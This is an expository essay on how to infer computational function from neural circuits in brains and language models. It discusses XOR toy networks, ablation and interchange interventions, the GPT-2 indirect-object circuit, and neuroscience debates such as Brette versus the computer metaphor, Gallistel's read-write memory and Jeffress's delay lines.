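# Which inferences from neural network circuits to computational function are valid

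## Circuits, functions and the steps between them

A neural circuit is a set of parts of a network, together with the connections among them, that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. Neuroscientists use the word for groups of neurons in a nervous system. Artificial intelligence researchers have borrowed it for groups of components in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers in both fields represent circuits as diagrams of nodes and arrows, then draw conclusions about what the circuits compute. For example, they may conclude that some neurons in a fly keep track of its heading, or that part of a language model picks the right name to finish a sentence.

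In AI, this work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one idea behind it, which is that training gives a network an algorithm and different parts of the network learn different steps. Many neuroscientists think of brains in a similar way. But a diagram alone shows only which parts can influence which. Statements about computation need further evidence, and the evidence needed depends on the statement.

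### What a circuit diagram shows

In a nervous system, the nodes are neurons and the arrows are synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in all or part of a nervous system. White and colleagues published the first in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*, which has just over 300 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, from 2024, covers a fruit fly brain of about 10<sup>5</sup> neurons and 10<sup>8</sup> synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which together contain 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

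An arrow in such a map usually carries a count and a sign, and both are estimates. The count is the number of synapses that join the two neurons. Software finds the synapses in electron-microscope images and makes mistakes, so researchers commonly drop the weakest connections. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* cites an accuracy of about 95% once connections of fewer than five synapses are removed. The sign records whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits the receiving one. The wiring doesn't show this, so researchers infer it from the chemical transmitter that software predicts the sending neuron releases. Held, Bisen and colleagues (2025), in *Aminergic and peptidergic modulation of insulin-producing cells in Drosophila*, kept inputs of five synapses or more and wrote "unknown" wherever the confidence score for the transmitter fell below 0.62.

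The basic nodes of an artificial neural network are units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on some simple function of the total. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can read them exactly. But the file doesn't mark which parts of the network matter for a given behaviour, so a circuit is a selection that somebody has made. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network with at least one path from input to output. A great many subgraphs meet that definition, and only evidence about behaviour can justify calling one of them the circuit *for* something.

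The nodes need not be single units. Most language models are transformers, which treat text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stream at any depth is the sum of its starting values and everything that earlier components have written, which lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions. Some of these components are attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The others are small networks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information already at a position. The nodes in a diagram may be heads or MLPs, or they may be features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept. The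 arrows then stand for information that passes between components, and one arrow may summarize thousands of weights.

### Three things called function

People say that a circuit "has a function" in at least three senses.

A network's input-output function specifies which output it gives for each input. Its algorithm is the set of intermediate variables and steps that compute that function. The causal role of a part is the operation it performs within the algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cash register, whose input-output function is addition. The register may use different algorithms to add, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying, or working in binary. If one wheel stores the carried digit, storing that digit is the wheel's causal role. Observing that the register stops when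 the wheel is removed is not enough to identify this role, since removing the power cord also stops the register.

The cash register example comes from discussions of a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. Marr held that an information-processing system needs description at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and the steps it uses to transform it. The implementation level covers which physical parts carry out those steps. A paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues gives a sample claim about language models for each level. The computational claim is that a model can complete grammatical sentences. The algorithmic claim is that the model first locates the subject, then works out whether it is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb. The implementation claim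 is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject.

The senses of "function" fit this scheme, but not all at a single level. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) points out that a description at the computational level must contain at least an input-output function. An algorithm belongs to the algorithmic level. A causal role spans two levels, because it assigns a physical part to a step. For van Bree, a neural mechanism requires both levels, so neither an inventory of neurons and synapses nor a computational model that isn't tied to the brain is enough. By the same standard, proof that a brain region causally contributes to memory or language indicates where a mechanism probably lies, but not how it works.

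Inferring a network's algorithm from its input-output function is unsafe because a given task usually has many possible algorithms (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). The network may not use the one a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock. A person might do this with ordinary carrying, but the transformer used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

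### One function, two algorithms

The smallest useful example is exclusive-or, or XOR. It takes two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two formulas for it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

One formula, the cancelling formula, checks whether either input is on, then cancels the result if both are. The other, the two-case formula, checks separately for each of the two cases in which exactly one input is on. The table gives every intermediate value.

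| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network with two hidden units (units between input and output) can implement either formula. Each unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the cancelling network, both hidden units receive A and B with weight +1. The one with a threshold of 0.5 computes "A or B", and the one with a threshold of 1.5 computes "A and B". The output unit subtracts the "and" unit's output from the "or" unit's and has a threshold of 0.5. In the two-case network, one hidden unit receives A with weight +1 and B with weight −1, the other receives them with the signs reversed, and the output unit adds the two results. All three units have a threshold of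 0.5.

Comparing inputs with outputs cannot separate these networks, because they give the same output for all four possible inputs. The value "A and B" distinguishes them. When both inputs are on, both hidden units are on in the cancelling network and off in the two-case network. The networks also differ on the inputs 0,1 and 1,0, which produce identical hidden activity in the cancelling network, so its hidden units don't preserve which input was on, while those in the two-case network do.

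### Reading, removing and swapping

To find out what happens between input and output, researchers record activity or interfere with it.

In decoding, the recording method, a researcher trains a simple statistical model, often called a probe, to predict some quantity from the activity of a set of neurons or units. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that quantity. A probe can recover the XOR answer from the hidden units of either network, so that result would not distinguish them. A probe for "both inputs are on" succeeds on the cancelling network and fails on the two-case network. However, it would also succeed on the two-case network if someone added a spare unit that switches on when both inputs are on and sends its output nowhere, even though the algorithm would be unchanged. Van Bree makes the same point with a car's speedometer, whose pointer predicts the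 speed very accurately but does nothing to move the car.

Ablation means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. In animals this is a lesion or a temporary inactivation. In an artificial network it means setting the part's activity to zero, or to its average over some set of inputs. Ablation tests necessity: does the behaviour need this part? The opposite experiment keeps the part and replaces everything else, which tests sufficiency: can this part produce the behaviour without the rest? Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. If $M$ measures performance and $S$ is the set of parts in question,

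$$\text{necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(\text{activity of } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{intact network})}$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\text{activity of everything except } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{intact network})}$$

A high score for necessity does not imply a high score for sufficiency, or vice versa. If a network has two copies of a component, each may be sufficient even though neither is necessary. A power supply is necessary for a device to work but is not sufficient on its own.

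A necessity score is also weak evidence of a unit's role. Silencing the "A and B" unit in the cancelling network produces a wrong answer on one input in four. So does silencing either hidden unit in the two-case network, although the units have different roles. Here the pattern of errors distinguishes the units, because silencing each one causes errors in a different row or rows of the table, but a single number for the drop in performance leaves that pattern out.

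An interchange intervention replaces a part's activity on one input, the base, with its activity on another input, the donor, and then lets the network continue. Suppose the base is A = 1, B = 0, the donor is A = 0, B = 1, and one hidden unit is swapped at a time. In the cancelling network, each hidden unit has the same value on both inputs, so swapping either one leaves the output at 1. In the two-case network, bringing in the donor's value for "A and not B" leaves both hidden units at 0, so the output drops to 0, which is the wrong answer for both the base and the donor. The two formulas predict different results, so the experiment can decide between them.

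Interchange interventions test a prediction about what a part's activity *stands for*, whereas ablation tests only whether the part matters. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the one the proposed algorithm predicts. Computing it requires an alignment map, which specifies which units correspond to which variables in the algorithm. The map is obvious in a network built by hand, but in a trained network it is part of the hypothesis. Trained networks can also contain many circuits that compute the same function. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in one small network that each computed XOR perfectly.

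### A circuit in a language model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to trace an algorithm through a language model. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each, performs a task called indirect-object identification. For example, if a sentence begins "After Mary and John arrived at the park, John handed the ball to", the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The researchers measured this preference by the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two names before it converts them into probabilities. The average gap was 3.56.

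"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) proposes that GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence in three steps: identify all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The paper assigns these steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Kind of head | Proposed role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", find the first one and record that the name has already occurred, and where |
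| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Use that copy to reach the same result as the Duplicate Token Heads by another route |
| S-Inhibition | Pass the record to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | Find the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | Do the same with the opposite sign, which lowers the score of the name |
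| Backup Name Mover | Copy the name when the ordinary Name Movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced one head's output along one chosen route with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They added heads that caused a large fall to the circuit, then searched for heads that influence those. They then tested the heads' roles separately. For example, they computed what each of the three Name Movers would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

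The circuit is largely sufficient. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all other heads with averages, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The test of necessity was more surprising, because removing all three Name Movers, the heads that contribute most to the right answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The eight Backup Name Movers had compensated for the loss. Someone relying on ablation alone would have concluded that the Name Movers were nearly irrelevant.

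The paper leaves a good deal open about how well this evidence supports the three-step algorithm. The diagram has no MLPs, yet removing every MLP after the first leaves the model unable to do the task. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, by as much as 3.09 on a scale where normal performance is 3.56. The most telling test may be one that used sentences in which both names occur twice. Step two should then remove both names and leave nothing to output. The model did get worse, preferring the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%, which supports the idea that it relies on detecting duplicates. But it still preferred the right name in the large majority of cases, and the three steps as stated do not explain how.

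Researchers still use the task as a test case because the right answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is a published circuit to compare with (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026). Later results give reason to be careful about calling any one circuit *the* circuit for the task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last token, meaning that swapping those heads switches the model to the donor's answer more than 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small, that set has three heads. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' figure of 26, since they wanted the whole route from the names to the output, but the difference shows how much the size of a circuit depends on the question. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more awkward problem in *Are We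 Recovering Mechanisms?*. They find that the usual intervention-based scores can rank a circuit above one of equal size that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

### When an inference is valid

An inference from a circuit to a function is valid when the evidence rules out the rival mechanisms that would make the conclusion false. The truth table is enough to show that a network computes XOR, but not that it uses the cancelling formula, because a two-case network would produce the same table. The swap between 1,0 and 0,1 rules out the two-case network. Inferring the cancelling formula from the table alone would be invalid even if the conclusion happened to be right.

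He, Wu and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. For a claim about a mechanism they define a quantity $D^*$, which is roughly the amount of information that one trial of the best available experiment provides for telling the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would falsify the claim. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is above zero, establishing the claim with an error probability of $\alpha$ takes at least

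$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. With $\alpha$ at 5% the numerator is about 3, so a $D^*$ of 0.1 means at least 30 trials. One of their examples is a pair of four-unit networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow the same probabilities at the moment of response. For an experimenter who can only set the input and read that output, $D^*$ is zero. Recording a single interior unit as well brings the odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. More data of the old kind would never have helped.

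Everything then turns on which rivals are live, and these differ from one kind of conclusion to the next:

- From a resemblance between a circuit and a piece of engineering, researchers conclude that the circuit works as the device does. The resemblance may hold for the drawing and fail for the computation.
- From wiring they conclude what a circuit computes. The two hidden units of the cancelling network have identical input wiring and compute different things, because their thresholds differ.
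- From decoding or damage they conclude what a part does. The information may sit there unused, or the part may matter in the way a power cord does.
- From a match under interchange interventions they conclude that a network implements an algorithm. The match may owe more to a very flexible alignment map than to the network, or the swap may have set off a pathway that is normally idle.
- From one explanation that passes the tests they conclude that it is the explanation. Another circuit or another algorithm may pass the same tests.
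- From a description in terms of neurons, heads or features they conclude what the algorithm is. A different choice of units may yield a different algorithm.
- From one network and one set of inputs they conclude something about other inputs, other training runs or other animals. Degeneracy, the production of the same behaviour by different structures or settings, may defeat the generalisation.

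## Computer analogies and when they override evidence

Researchers often work out what a circuit does by comparing it with something engineers have built. Neurons that keep firing after a signal ends resemble a memory register, and a trained network resembles a program whose source code is lost. These comparisons are useful for generating hypotheses, but they also bring in assumptions about which parts a circuit must have. The long dispute over whether the brain is a computer is largely about those assumptions.

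### Four different claims

Arguments about brains, networks and computers tend to run four claims together, although each commits its holder to something different.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The brain is a programmable computer | The brain holds instructions, fixed machinery executes them, and someone or something can replace them with others |
| The brain computes | Brain activity stands for things in the world, and the brain transforms it according to some rule |
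| A circuit carries out a particular algorithm | The circuit has states that match the algorithm's intermediate variables and change as its steps require |
| A trained network is like a compiled program | The network's activity divides into variables that people can understand one at a time, and its weights into operations on them |

A mechanical adder made of marbles and levers carries out an algorithm, binary addition, but nobody can program it. To make it multiply, someone would have to rebuild it. There are also systems that compute without any obvious list of steps. Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, describes the brainstem circuits that hold the eyes still after they move. These circuits receive a signal for the eyes' velocity $v$ and produce a signal for their position $p$, which is the integral of velocity over time:

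$$p(t) = p(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds$$

Neurons that excite one another can keep such a running total continuously. It is much more natural to say that they compute an integral than that they follow a procedure.

Evidence for one claim may do nothing for another. Proof that a network computes XOR, for instance, leaves its algorithm open.

### Brette's argument

The neuroscientist Romain Brette denies that the brain is a programmable computer and doubts that anyone has shown it to run algorithms. The core of the argument in Brette's *Brains as Computers* (2022) has four steps:

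1. A computer is a programmable thing, and a program is a set of explicit instructions that specifies in advance what the system will do.
2. The brain is literally a computer, then, only if it contains programs that something can change arbitrarily. There must also be a line between the programs and the machinery that runs them, because otherwise the programs would not settle what the system does.
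3. Nobody and nothing programs the brain in this sense.
4. Words such as "hardware", "algorithm" and "code" therefore enter neuroscience as metaphors, which writers use without stating a comparison that anyone could check.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought that the mind programs the brain, but few neuroscientists now believe in a mind separate from the brain. Evolution is another candidate for the programmer, but Brette's *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) objects that natural selection works on random changes without a goal, and that the genome specifies proteins and contains no map of the synapses. The brain does not program itself either, because learning changes synapses only in the ways that particular biological processes allow, so a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess. Finally, synaptic strengths look like a program only because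 a modeller holds them fixed while the model runs. In a living brain they keep changing along with everything else.

Brette thinks the computer metaphor appeals to people for a circular reason. In the seventeenth century a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and words such as "memory" were applied to people before they were applied to machines. Neuroscientists now use the same words to explain people. This can make it seem that someone has explained how neurons give rise to thought, even when nobody has.

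One argument against saying that the brain runs algorithms starts from the textbook definition of an algorithm, a sequence of elementary operations that turns an input into an output. The planets follow physical laws but don't carry out a sequence of operations, so the solar system doesn't run an algorithm. Brette says the same of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the voltage across a neuron's membrane. A computer can simulate the equations step by step, but the membrane doesn't take those steps. Anyone who says that a brain circuit runs an algorithm therefore has to identify the elementary operations. Some people reply that "the brain runs algorithms" is a theory about abstract properties, not a metaphor. Brette answers in *What is computational neuroscience?* that an abstract expression can still be a metaphor, as "casting light on an issue" is even though it refers to no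 particular lamp.

Steps 1 to 4 are persuasive about programmability, but they do not apply to the marble adder, which adds by a definite procedure even though nobody programs it. The remaining objection to the claim that particular circuits run algorithms is that it needs evidence. This objection is fair, and a researcher can try to provide that evidence one circuit at a time.

### Replies from the other side

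Brette's 2022 paper partly answers the neuroscientists Richards and Lillicrap, who regard the whole dispute as semantic. They define a computer as physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function. Artificial neural networks can approximate any function, and brains can presumably do at least as much, so by this definition brains are literally computers. If "computer" means something like a laptop, with a central processor and a step-by-step program, brains are clearly not computers. Brette objects that "can in theory" leaves out the need for a programmer. A big enough pile of transistors isn't a computer, but it could also compute any function if somebody wired it up correctly.

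The definition of "computer" matters less for interpreting circuits than either side's tone suggests. Even if Richards and Lillicrap are right that the brain could compute anything, it does not follow that a given group of neurons computes a heading, a sum or anything else in particular.

Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, answers three older objections to the idea that the brain is a computer. The first is that brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time, but modern computers do many things at once. The second is that brains are analog and computers digital, but most early computers were analog, and nobody knows which description fits the brain. The third is that computers have no emotions, which doesn't show that emotions aren't a product of computation. Marcus thinks the idea will be useful if it guides research, and gives the example of a field-programmable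 gate array, a chip made of many small logic blocks that engineers can configure separately, so that one does arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. Marcus and two colleagues suggested that the brain might have a similar stock of building blocks, for tasks such as constructing sequences or routing information. This research programme could succeed, but as stated it is hard to see which discovery would count against it, because almost any circuit does something that a person could list as a building block.

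Another defence drops the word "computer" but keeps "algorithm". The distinction between hardware and software makes no sense for a marble adder, and perhaps not for the brain either. If a fast external computer, linked by radio, replaced every neuron in an animal except those that sense the world or drive muscles and glands, the animal should behave as before, given the right program. A computer could not replace the spleen this way, because it cannot filter blood. If the thought experiment is right, the important thing about most of the brain is how it processes information. This supports the claim that the brain computes, but it doesn't show which algorithm the brain uses, because the replacement computer could use any algorithm with the same input-output function.

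David Marr, whose three levels of description appeared earlier, took a position between these camps. He agreed that the brain is a computer "in a sense" but held, in a passage Brette quotes, that "to say this without qualification is misleading". He preferred to call it an information-processing device. Marr's *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) uses computers to test whether an explanation is complete. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists had found single neurons that responded to bugs, edges or hands. Marr pointed out that someone who records single elements inside an ordinary computer is unlikely to discover what they do, a worry that researchers later tested on a real microprocessor. Physiologists had assumed that brains were easier, but finding a neuron that responds to hands did not enable anyone to program a hand detector. When researchers tried to write programs that see, even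 finding the edges of objects was very hard, because shadows and textures produce false edges and real edges fade out. Using computers this way does not require believing that the brain resembles one. An abstract for a talk listed by World Wide makes a similar point about the present debate: computational ideas are useful because they help people build models of brain processes, whether or not the brain counts as a computer.

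### Weights as a compiled program

Mechanistic interpretability is usually compared to reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, with named variables and readable instructions, and a compiler translates it into a binary file that a processor can execute but that no longer contains the names. A reverse engineer works backwards from the binary to something a person can read. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field by this analogy, and *Transformer Circuits* describes the goal of one group at the AI company Anthropic as turning language models into "human-understandable computer programs".

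*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, is the fullest statement of the computer analogy. Olah compares a network's weights with a program's binary, its architecture with the processor that runs the binary, and its activity on a given input with the contents of memory. Neurons, or directions in the space of activity, correspond to variables.

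Olah uses this comparison to argue that researchers must divide a network's activity into pieces they can understand separately before the weights will make sense to them. Nobody can understand a large network by trying every input, since even 100 on-off inputs have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations. A reverse engineer can't try every input to a program either, but can read its code, which is finite however many inputs the program accepts. To understand a line such as `y = x + 5`, though, the reverse engineer has to know what `x` and `y` stand for, which requires dividing the memory into variables and finding out what each one represents.

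Brette's objection about programming has little force for artificial networks, because engineers can replace one set of weights with another and keep the same architecture. Brette even accepts that deep learning models are algorithmic. However, the algorithm everyone can agree on is the long list of multiplications and additions in the file. Researchers hope there is also a much shorter description in terms of names, subjects or dates, but the computer analogy doesn't guarantee that one exists. Somebody wrote down a compiled program's variables before the compiler removed their names, whereas a trained network has no source code to recover, because training produces its weights by adjusting random values a little at a time.

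Researchers also don't agree on what in a network corresponds to a program's variable. They usually say "feature", but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls that notion "central yet elusive", and Olah concedes that a good definition is surprisingly hard to find. The analogy does lead to a prediction. Processors handle memory in bytes, which encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. Similarly, many layers of a network apply a simple function to each neuron separately, which should encourage the network to use one neuron per feature. Olah reports that this often happens, but also that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can keep the analogy by allowing variables to be directions that span several neurons. That may well be correct, but it gives them many more ways to find a variable, so finding one is weaker evidence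 for the analogy.

Some researchers find software a poor analogy for neural networks and have proposed others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in an essay on interpretability that modern AI systems are opaque in a fundamentally different way from traditional software, though he still expects researchers to succeed in looking inside them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University compares a language model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) likens studying language models to biology, where evolution's simple principles have produced very intricate mechanisms, though it also describes its goal as reverse engineering. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine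 (2025), prefers the analogy of evolutionary biology. She adapts a famous line about evolution to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

The choice of analogy affects what researchers expect to find. Someone who compares a network to a compiled program will tend to assume that each part has a purpose, while someone who thinks of evolution will take seriously the possibility that a part is left over from early training. They can check by saving copies of the network as it trains and seeing when the part appears and whether the behaviour ever depended on it.

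Theoretical computer science offers a more pessimistic comparison. There, a circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and a small circuit need not have a short explanation. Complexity theorists struggled for decades to prove even basic facts about what small general circuits cannot do. If neural networks are similar, training may find circuits that work well but that nobody can summarise. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But a trained network might be much easier to understand than the worst case, and researchers can understand particular circuits even if no method works for all of them.

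AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes years of disappointing results to a flawed founding assumption, and notes that Google DeepMind had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, its leading technique for mechanistic interpretability. Slow progress is only weak evidence against the compiled-program picture, since large compiled programs are also slow to reverse-engineer.

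### How an analogy can displace evidence

The charge that analogies override data would be easy to dismiss if it meant that scientists ignore their measurements. Usually something subtler happens.

A computer analogy supplies the candidate functions that a researcher considers for a circuit. If these include only functions that engineers have names for, such as filtering, storing or comparing, one of them will fit the recordings best even if none is right. Fitting better than the other candidates therefore does little to rule out a mechanism that nobody considered.

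Computer vocabulary can lead readers to accept a claim about function before anyone has tested it. Calling a group of neurons a "memory" suggests that other neurons read from it, and calling an attention head a "Name Mover" makes a claim about its causal role. Wang and colleagues had evidence for that label in GPT-2 small because they tested what the heads copy. Readers who see only the circuit diagram can't tell from the label whether anyone ran such a test.

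Finally, researchers can account for results that don't fit by adding hypotheses. This becomes a problem when the only support for an added hypothesis is the result it was added to explain. When removing the Name Movers barely harmed GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues proposed that other heads act as backups. Their hypothesis avoided this problem because they could look for the backups and measure them.

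Two disputes in neuroscience show how hard it can be to tell these situations apart.

### Gallistel's read-write memory

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for food on a winding path that can take it hundreds of metres from its nest, then heads home in a straight line. Many researchers explain this by dead reckoning, in which the ant keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. If it walks a distance $d_t$ in direction $\theta_t$, the sums are

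$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d_t\cos\theta_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + d_t\sin\theta_t$$

An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north must travel 50 metres back along the diagonal. To do so, it needs some record of both totals.

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues from such cases that the brain must contain something closer to a computer's memory than the standard theory in neuroscience describes. Animals remember quantities, such as distances and durations, and later calculate with them. Brain Science Podcast's *Memory* summarises his argument that calculation needs a memory that can be both read and written. In a computer this memory is addressable, meaning that the machine can find each value by its location. On the standard theory, learning strengthens or weakens synapses, and so records associations between events. Gallistel objects that associations alone cannot hold facts and numbers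 (*Cellular computation and cognition*, 2023). He proposes that neurons write numbers into molecules inside the cell, possibly RNA or DNA (Brain Inspired's *BI 126 Randy Gallistel*).

Gallistel makes the same complaint about his critics that they make about him. *The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021) says that neuroscientists search for the engram, the physical trace of a memory, within a framework that goes back to the philosopher John Locke and predates information theory, the science of computation and the discovery that molecules carry hereditary information. If that is right, "association" is itself an old analogy that has limited what people look for.

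The argument's weakest step is from what the ant must do to the parts it must have. In *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* (2014), Mole argues that an existing neural network model by Bernardet, Bermúdez i Badia and Verschure meets Gallistel's challenges. One working model is enough to refute the claim that such networks *cannot* do dead reckoning, although it doesn't show that ants use it. preLights' *Can the insect path integration memory be a bump attractor?* discusses another candidate, in which a group of neurons sustains a local bump of activity. The bump's position stores the total and shifts as the insect moves. The memory needs no address if the same neurons always send the total to the same steering circuit.

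The contrast between computers and neural networks also has a problem. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) points out that Gallistel and his co-author, Adam King, never define "neural network", and that digital computers are themselves a specialised kind of neural network. Suppose two threshold units each stay on unless inhibited, and each inhibits the other. Only one can be on at a time. A brief signal that silences the active unit lets the other switch on, and the new state lasts after the signal ends. The pair is a one-bit read-write memory, and computer chips use circuits of a similar design. So even if Gallistel is right that brains need read-write memory, it doesn't follow that the memory lies inside the neurons.

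Morgan (2020), in *Against neuroclassicism*, treats Gallistel's reasoning as "armchair neuroscience". This criticism seems fair when applied to the claim that brains must have a particular component, but the underlying question is real. A bump of activity is well suited to keeping one running total, but it is less obvious how fixed circuits of this sort would store many places, amounts and durations, each learned once and available for many later uses.

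Attempts to bring in physical evidence have so far missed the central point. Chen and colleagues concluded from cultured neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia* that a long-term memory could return after the synaptic changes that expressed it had gone. Trettenbrein (2015) took this as support for Gallistel and King. The result may well be evidence about where memories last, but a memory that survives outside synapses need not be a number or have an address.

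The defence of the synaptic theory also has a weakness, because it relies on a broader version of the theory. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018) replies to Trettenbrein that neurophysiologists don't regard the synapse as the sole site of memory, and points to molecular, cellular and circuit-level changes. Two years earlier, the introduction to *What is memory?* (2016) had reported a clear consensus that engrams are stored in specific assemblies of synapses. The broader theory is easier to defend because it rules out less. If any lasting change in a neuron counts as support, experiments like the one on *Aplysia* can no longer test the theory.

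A better test of Gallistel's proposal would look for a molecule whose state changes with the distance an ant has walked. If the proposal is right, altering that molecule should make the ant walk too far or not far enough, by an amount the supposed code predicts. If a bump of neural activity stores the distance instead, shifting the bump should change how far the ant walks.

### Jeffress's delay lines

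A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. People can detect differences of a few tens of microseconds, and in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure them. In this circuit, signals from each ear travel along axons, the fibres that carry signals from neurons. The axons act as delay lines, which in engineering are components that hold back a signal for a fixed time. The two sets of axons meet at a row of coincidence detectors, neurons that each fire most when signals from both ears arrive together.

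Suppose a sound arrives at the left ear 200 microseconds early. The signals coincide at the neuron whose left-hand path is 200 microseconds slower than its right-hand path. That neuron fires most, and its place in the row indicates where the sound came from. If $L$ and $R$ are the signals from the two ears, a neuron with an internal delay of $\tau$ responds roughly in proportion to

$$C(\tau) = \int L(t-\tau)\,R(t)\,dt$$

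which mathematicians call the cross-correlation of the two signals. It peaks where $\tau$ equals the difference in arrival time.

Anatomists and physiologists can test Jeffress's model. If it is right, there should be orderly delay lines. *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* (2014) explains that the neurons' best delays should also fall within the range that the animal's head can produce. Carr and Konishi later found such a circuit in barn owls, in the nucleus laminaris, part of the brainstem. This was a real success for the model, because Jeffress had described the arrangement decades before anyone saw it.

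Nobody has found the same structure in mammals, according to *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* (2022). The paper also notes that the best delays in an ideal Jeffress circuit would centre on zero at nearly all sound frequencies, whereas the measured ones centre on about one-eighth of a sound wave's cycle in each hemisphere. That is 250 microseconds at 500 hertz and 125 at 1,000 hertz. In gerbils and guinea pigs, most of the neurons respond to a broad range of delays, and their best delays lie at the edge of the natural range or beyond it, according to *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* (2018). No outside sound can cause a delay beyond that range, so a neuron that responds most to such a delay is a poor marker of where a sound is.

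Such a neuron could still help locate sounds, because its firing rate changes steeply across the natural range even though it peaks outside it. If neurons in each hemisphere prefer sounds from one side, the brain could estimate a sound's location by comparing how strongly the two groups fire. Researchers call this a rate code, as opposed to Jeffress's place code.

Early behavioural evidence could not distinguish between these circuits. Models based on cross-correlation had predicted many results of human listening experiments, and people took this as support for delay lines. But cross-correlation describes how outputs relate to inputs, and other circuits can approximate it. Varying loudness is a more useful test. When a sound gets quieter, the peak in a place code should stay at the same neuron, whereas in a rate code the lower firing can change the estimated location. *Population rate-coding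 predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity* (2019) tested this in people and found the dependence on intensity that the rate code predicts.

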